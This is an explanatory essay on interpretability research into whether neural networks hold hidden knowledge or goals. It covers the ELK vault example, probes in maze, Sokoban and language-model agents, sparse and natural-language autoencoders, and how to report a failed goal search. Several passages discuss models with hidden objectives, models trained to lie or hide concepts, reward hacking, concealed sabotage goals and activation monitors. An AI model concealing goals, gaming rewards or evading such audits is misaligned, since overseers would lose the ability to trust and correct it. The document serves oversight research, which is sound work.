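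A person thinks of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The predictor might have one variable for each position (x, y, z), recording what is there. Suppose the vault measures 10 by 10 by 4 metres and the predictor divides it into one-metre cubes. When asked whether the diamond is in the vault, the reporter can check all 400 cubes and answer "yes" if any of them contains a diamond. Christiano and colleagues call this reporter the direct translator.

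Another reporter, the human simulator, looks only at the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person would conclude from them.

| Event | Diamond in any of the 400 cubes | Camera shows a diamond | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| A clumsy theft | no | no | no | no |
| A theft hidden by a fake video | no | yes | no | yes |

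The owners can train the reporter only on events that people can judge correctly, like the first two. Both reporters score perfectly on those events, just as "black" and "mine" are the same label on black's turns. Nanda could tell those labels apart by testing a probe on white's turns, because anyone can replay an Othello game. The owners can't run a similar test because nobody can label the hidden thefts. If people mislabel a theft in the training data, the human simulator fits that data better than the other reporter does.

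Christiano and colleagues tried several ways to rule out the human simulator and found a counterexample to each. One was to prefer the simpler reporter, since a translator needs only a kind of dictionary, while a simulator needs a model of human reasoning. This works if the dictionary is short. But if the predictor represents individual atoms, the translator has to identify which arrangements of atoms make up a diamond. As the predictor grows more detailed, the dictionary could become longer than the model of human reasoning.

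Another idea was for people to learn, with AI assistance, to describe the world as the predictor does, so that they could label more events. But the description that predicts best might contain nothing corresponding to "diamond" or "robber", a problem Christiano and colleagues call an ontology mismatch. Translating between the two vocabularies takes a single multiplication in Othello, c = m·t, and a search through 400 cubes in the vault. For a much more capable system, nobody knows how long the translation would be or how to recognise a correct one. Christiano and colleagues hope that it might "click into place" once found, but they wanted a way to check this that would work for any predictor.

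CCS is a possible answer to this problem because it doesn't need people to label the difficult events. But consistency alone doesn't distinguish the translator from the human simulator, whose answers are also consistent. Someone fooled by the fake video will say that the diamond is there and deny that it is gone.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes experiments on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Linear probes, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave the wrong one. Cooney's later results with models trained to lie were less encouraging. In both studies the researchers knew the right answers and could put them in ordinary words, so neither study tested what happens when a model's concepts have no short translation into ours.

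## Looking for goals when the right labels are unknown

A researcher training a truth probe can label "Paris is in France" as true in advance, but nobody has comparable labels for goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, note that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to AI agents. Many goals can predict the same behaviour. Behaviour that looks purposeful may also come from a collection of habits, in which case the network has no single variable for a probe to find.

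An observer can in principle identify an agent's goal from its behaviour alone, but only under strong assumptions. The agent has to see its whole environment, choose the best actions for its goal and generalise perfectly, and the observer has to be able to design new environments to test it in. Arghal and colleagues think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models. Such an agent may fail at a task despite having the goal, because it lacks the ability. An agent with an unwanted goal may also behave well whenever good behaviour serves that goal.

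### Goals, preferences and descriptions

People use the word "goal" for at least three things, and a simple example shows how they differ. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of five squares, and during training a piece of cheese is always at the right-hand end. The table describes three agents that would reach the cheese.

| What the agent holds | How it chooses a move | What it does if the cheese is at the left end |
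|---|---|---|
| The position of the cheese | Steps towards that position | Goes left |
| A fixed score for each square, rising from left to right | Steps to the neighbour with the higher score | Goes right |
| Nothing about the destination | Always steps right | Goes right |

During training, all three agents walk right and get the cheese. An observer who described each as trying to reach the cheese would predict every move correctly. This is an attributed goal, a description that predicts behaviour regardless of what happens inside the agent. Only the agent that holds the cheese's position has a represented goal, an internal state that specifies a destination and determines where the agent goes. The agent with the scores has a represented preference. It ranks the squares but doesn't record what makes one better than another.

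An agent whose preferences are scored from 1 to 5 would make the same moves if those scores were squared, so a researcher can't tell from its behaviour which set to use as labels. The choice affects a linear probe's results, as it did for distance and its square.

A system might also have no stable goal. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes research from January 2026 on whether AI systems fail by systematically pursuing goals that nobody intended or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. A search for hidden goals would miss the second kind of failure.

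### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights and receives each maze as a picture. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 by 5 squares at the top right, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" predicted nearly the same behaviour, much as "black" and "mine" are the same label on black's turns in Othello. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

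Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. The network reached the cheese in about 71 percent of them. A simple statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time. Even for routes of the same length, the network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was closer in a straight line. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals and that the context determines which one it pursues. But these statistics are equally consistent with a single, more complicated goal, such as "reach the cheese if it is near, and otherwise the corner".

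About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each with 16 by 16 numbers. Mini and colleagues then inspected pictures of these channels for mazes with the cheese in different places. In 11 channels, the high values moved with the cheese. To test whether these channels carry the cheese's position, they replaced the activations in them with those from another maze. When the other maze had the cheese in a different place, the network's most probable move at the point where the routes separate changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. The channels therefore mostly carry the position of the cheese, but also something else that affects the network's choice.

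Mini and colleagues set one of 32,768 activations, located in channel 55, to +5.5, and the network often went to the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this with the geometric mean of the probabilities of each correct step along the direct path to the target. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares without cheese, the mean was 0.647 for edits to channel 55 and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. At these values, the probability of walking a ten-step path without a wrong step would be 1.3 and 2.6 percent respectively, although the network could still arrive after a detour. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

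It is less clear that these channels represent a goal. If they encoded the network's destination, the network should always go to the position they encode. But it sometimes didn't go to the edited position, just as it sometimes doesn't go to real cheese. The channels therefore seem to represent where the cheese is rather than where the network is going. A network trained to avoid cheese could have the same channels. The cheese is a goal because of how later layers respond to its position, and the edits show that they respond this way but don't explain it.

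The corner is harder to find inside the network. Mini and colleagues identified no channels for it, but they computed a "top-right vector" by changing a maze so that its reachable top-right point was higher and taking the difference in activations between the two versions. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make it less likely. Subtracting a similar vector for the cheese made the network less likely to go to the cheese, often as though the cheese were invisible, but adding it had no effect.

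The difference may arise because the cheese is in a different place in each maze, while the corner hardly moves. A network has to locate the cheese before it can go there, but a built-in tendency to go up and right would be enough to reach the corner. A researcher who looked only for a variable that records the corner's position could find nothing and conclude that the network doesn't pursue the corner, even though it goes there in many mazes.

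### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. Each of the network's three main layers holds 32 numbers for every square of the 8 by 8 board.

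Bush and colleagues based their labels on how the game works. They guessed that the network would plan square by square, because what happens to a square depends on its neighbours, so they gave each square two labels. The first is the direction of the agent's next move onto the square, or "never" if it won't step there again. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square, or "never" if it won't. Both labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could assign them only after watching the rest of the level.

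They also tried other labels. Each score in the first row of the table is the F1 score in the best layer, averaged over the five possible answers, and a perfect score is 1. Linear probes that received the raw board instead of the activations scored only 0.23 and 0.25.

| Labels | Result with linear probes |
|---|---|
| Direction of the next move onto a square; direction of the next push off it | 0.86; 0.93 |
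| Only whether the agent will step onto the square, or push a box off it | Slightly better |
| Direction of the next move off a square; direction of the next push onto it | Somewhat worse |
| The agent's action 1, 2, … or 10 steps from now | Only a little better than with the raw board |

The labels in the last row are lists of future actions, the most obvious way to describe a plan. Probes for these labels did poorly, even though they could read the whole board's activations and had 64 times as many weights. Someone who had tried only these labels might have concluded that the network doesn't plan.

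A map of future moves contains much of the same information as a list of future actions. To find the next action, one looks for the neighbouring square that the agent will enter from its current position. To find the action after that, one repeats the search from the new square. Each search depends on the result of the previous one, so a single weighted sum can't carry them out. Bush and colleagues add that the map often contains several paths and doesn't show which the agent will follow first. They conclude that the network doesn't plan by forming a list of actions, but the failed probes only make a linear record of such a list unlikely.

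The stronger evidence for the square-by-square plan comes from edits. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route. In the last layer, 98.8 percent of edits to the agent's route succeeded, as did 80.6 percent of edits to a box's route. With vectors from untrained probes, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

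Edits could also improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, pushing the nearest box straight onto a target blocks a corridor that the agent needs. The agent solved none of these levels by default, but it solved most of them when the researchers made it wait a few steps first. During such waits, the plan that the probes read from the network became more accurate. Adding part of the right plan to the activations also let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have failed, without any waiting.

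The network represents routes and uses them, but the routes don't show what the agent's goal is. During training, the agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed onto a target and another 10 for completing the level, and lost a little at every step. The same routes would make sense for an agent that aimed to complete levels, collect points or put boxes on targets. The network also outputs an estimate of its future reward, because its training method requires one. This estimate represents a preference, but it doesn't specify what the reward is for.

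### Goals in language models

Researchers studying planning in language models face a similar choice of labels. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes linear probes trained to predict the word or word piece that a model will write k places later. On general text, accuracy fell as k grew, and at eight places ahead it was no better than guessing from word frequency. The study uses this failure as a control for probes trained to predict a more specific label, the rhyming word at the end of a poem's next line, from the line break before it. Like "the action in five steps", "the word eight places later" is easy for a researcher to define but may not correspond to anything the model computes in advance.

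Arghal and colleagues looked for goal-related information in GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text version of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. Their probe took an activation and the coordinates of one cell, and classified the cell as wall, open, agent, goal or padding. On grids of 11 by 11 cells, a two-layer probe was 75.7 percent accurate and a linear one was 39.1 percent accurate. They take this as a sign that the model encodes the grid non-linearly.

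The design of the linear probe offers another explanation. A linear probe with these inputs adds one number that depends on the activation to another that depends on the cell. When it chooses between "goal" and "open", the difference between its two scores is therefore

u(activation) + v(cell)

Suppose cell A is the goal and cell B is open in one grid, and the reverse is true in another. To get the first grid right, the probe needs u₁ + v(A) > 0 and u₁ + v(B) < 0, so v(A) must be larger than v(B). The second grid requires the opposite, so no linear probe of this kind can locate the goal in both grids, even if the activation records the goal's position along a direction. This is the same problem as the hallway lamp, with the grid and the cell as the two switches. A separate linear probe for each cell, as in Othello, would be a fairer test.

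The two-layer probe correctly labelled 83 to 99 percent of goal cells, depending on the size of the grid, though it also labelled nearby cells as "goal". To separate mistaken beliefs from missing goals, Arghal and colleagues used the probe's output to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, then worked out the best moves on this decoded grid. On average, 57.9 percent of the model's suboptimal moves would have been optimal on the decoded grid. This suggests that many of its mistakes came from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than the lack of a goal. But edits changed the model's moves only when made at all layers at once, so it remains unclear whether the model uses the information that the probe found.

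In this experiment, the researchers knew what goal to look for because the prompt named it. But the model also did something they hadn't asked for. When they placed a key that opened nothing in some grids, the model picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its suboptimal moves went towards it. When one of two equally short routes contained a key, the model collected it 67.3 percent of the time. One could say that the model has a second goal of collecting keys. Arghal and colleagues suspect it learned an association from its training data, since keys usually mean progress in games. A probe for the goal square can't distinguish between these explanations, because neither concerns the goal square.

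Other researchers probe for kinds of behavior instead of goals. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire built probes that detect this signal in real time. Reward hacking is easier to label than a goal because people can check whether a particular solution involves cheating. But a model might represent that it is cheating without having high scores as a goal, just as the maze network can represent where the cheese is without going there.

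### Finding features without labels

If nobody knows the right labels, it is natural to look for a method that doesn't need any. The most common one is the sparse autoencoder. It turns an activation x into a long list of features f, then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of the matrix D is a direction in activation space, usually with its length fixed at 1, and each number in f determines how much of that direction to add. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to reduce

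|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activation. The second penalizes active features, so that the autoencoder describes each activation with only a few of them. Researchers choose the penalty's weight λ and the number of features n. Afterwards, they look at the inputs that activate each feature and try to work out what it means.

Othello-GPT is a good test because researchers already know some of the features it uses. One researcher trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on layer 6 of a new copy of the network, then checked whether any single feature could identify the state of a square, such as "D3 is mine", with an AUROC above 0.9. Linear probes reached that threshold for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state. Single autoencoder features reached it for only 9, all of which concerned whether a square was empty.

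The penalty may explain much of this. Suppose an activation records two facts, A as one unit along one direction and B as one unit along a perpendicular direction. The table shows the penalty, before multiplying by λ, for two autoencoders that rebuild the activation perfectly.

| Facts that are true | Activation | One feature for A and one for B | An extra feature for "both" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
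| Only B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.41 |

The extra feature lowers the penalty because the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) is only 1.41 units long. The autoencoder then doesn't use the feature for A when both facts are true. That feature activates only when A is true and B is false, so it detects A poorly if the two facts often occur together. Training can therefore replace simple features with combinations, even when the network itself stores the simple ones along separate directions.

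A full description of an Othello board is also not sparse, since it needs one true label for each of the 64 squares. Discs of the same colour often form lines, so an autoencoder can use fewer active features by representing a whole line with one feature. The researcher found one such feature, which was most active when the five squares from F2 to F6 all held white discs.

The result depended on how the researcher trained the autoencoder. The first version used the same weights to compute the features and to rebuild the activation. With separate weights and a better choice of layer, the count rose from 9 to 33. The copy of Othello-GPT was also much weaker than the original, making illegal moves about 5 percent of the time instead of 0.01 percent. That weakness can't fully explain the result, because another team got similar results with the original network.

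The count also depends on what it means to find a feature. *Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* discusses the 33 features but instead judges autoencoders by whether the whole board can be reconstructed from their features together. By that standard, the combinations in the last table are not a failure, because A is true whenever either "A but not B" or "both" is active. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) even describes sparse autoencoder features on Othello-GPT as more robust and better separated than those from linear probes. These studies are compatible because an autoencoder can contain information about ownership without having a separate feature for any square.

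This difference matters a lot when the goal is unknown, because a researcher has to know to look for ownership before they can read it from a set of combined features. Someone who browsed the 1,024 features without that idea would find empty squares and lines of discs, and might never think of "mine" and "theirs". So although the method trains without labels, a person still has to supply them when interpreting the result.

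Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual neurons are understandable in models with up to trillions of weights, and that researchers should study them directly instead of extracting such lists. This would avoid distortions from the autoencoder's penalty. Researchers would still need labels, because someone has to describe what each neuron responds to, and a goal may depend on many neurons.

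### Translating activations into text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that tools such as sparse autoencoders "don't speak for themselves". Several newer methods therefore produce words. One, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a middle layer would affect the model's output and uses that estimate to translate an activation into tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that groups similar activations, gives little weight to groups with poor translations and filters out spurious tokens. The lens can produce only words and pieces of words from the model's vocabulary, so a concept that needs a whole sentence can appear only as a set of tokens that hint at it.

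Natural language autoencoders remove that restriction. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average of

|h − rebuilt(z)|²

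The texts capture 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of the texts by editing them. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a poem, which ends in "grab it", and the text for the following line break mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and adjusted related words to match. Then they turned the original and edited texts back into activations and added the difference to the model's activations. Without the edit, the model usually ended the next line with "rabbit". With a strong enough edit, it switched to words such as "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

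The texts also contain false statements. For example, if the input mentions a royal dynasty, the text may name a king who doesn't appear in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme is usually right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at several neighbouring positions.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective, and teams of researchers then searched for it. In their most relevant test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later gave this model to AI agents that carry out such investigations automatically. Agents that could read the translated activations found the cause of the model's misbehaviour more often than agents that couldn't. They could succeed even without the training data that had produced the objective, which earlier automated investigations had relied on. This matters because an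 investigator who can search the training data may find the objective already described there, while one who has only the model has to come up with the description.

The experiment still concerned an objective that people had chosen and could put into words. For other goals, the choice of concepts still matters because the translation has to be worded in some set of concepts. A good enough second model could rebuild the same activation from "D4 is black, and black is to move" as from "D4 is mine, and black is to move", so training would not favor either text. Similarly, "the model is trying to please the user" and "the model expects the user to approve" might lead to equally good reconstructions, although only the first describes a goal.

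The translator's initial training largely decides which concepts it uses. Before the main training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained it on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text, and it kept the style of those summaries. Without this preparation, it produced nonsense. The concepts in its texts are therefore likely to be ones that a language model would use to summarise a document for people. Ordinary language also has many words for intentions, such as "wants", "suspects" and "plans", which make it easy to describe a habit as a goal.

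A translation can also omit a goal. If the goal accounted for only 1 percent of the variation in the activations, a translation without it could score almost as well. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes similar blind spots for particular concepts in activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The paper studied 20 versions of a language model, each trained to hide one of five concepts. Linear probes could identify the concept from the activations in every setting tested, though they might partly have recognised the individual versions, since only four shared each concept. Even so, an oracle's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the concept is absent.

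The need for tools that read activations is nonetheless growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the company's interpretability team used to focus on breaking networks down into understandable components, but now prioritizes work that can help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading their output. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly.

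### What to report when a search finds no goal

Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes training an AI system to answer questions such as "Does the model have an objective it wouldn't admit to if asked directly?" The system would first have to turn the question into a testable criterion. Researchers who report finding no such goal should start by stating the criterion they used, including whether they looked for a represented destination, a preference or a pattern of behaviour, because a network can have one without the others.

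Researchers should also describe the inputs they used. A search that used only mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner could not have distinguished the maze network's two goals, however good the probes were. For each rival goal that matters, researchers should name situations in which it and the intended goal lead to different actions, and say whether the search included them. They should list all the labels they tried. If they used a sparse autoencoder or a translator, they should explain how they trained it, how much of the activations it failed to capture, and who or what put the results into words.

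Most importantly, the report should say how often the same method finds goals that someone has planted on purpose. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has a goal of the kind in question, and d the probability that the search would find it. If there are no false alarms, the probability that the model has such a goal after a search finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

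Suppose p, the probability that a model has such a goal, is 10 percent before testing. If a method that detects 80 percent of such goals finds nothing, the probability falls to 2.2 percent. With a method that detects only 30 percent, it falls to 7.2 percent. Estimating d, the method's detection rate, takes many test models. Even if a method finds the planted goal in 10 models out of 10, d could be as low as 74 percent (at the 95 percent confidence level).

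Planted goals are also probably easier to find than accidental ones, because a person has to describe a goal to plant it. Anthropic has tested whether its audits can catch models trained to sabotage the company openly, but success in those tests is weak evidence that audits would catch a goal that a model conceals or that has no simple name. The maze network's tendency to head for the corner was an accident of where the cheese happened to be. If someone had inspected all 128 channels for one that tracks the corner and found none, the accurate report would be that no channel at that layer visibly tracks it, even though the network often goes there.
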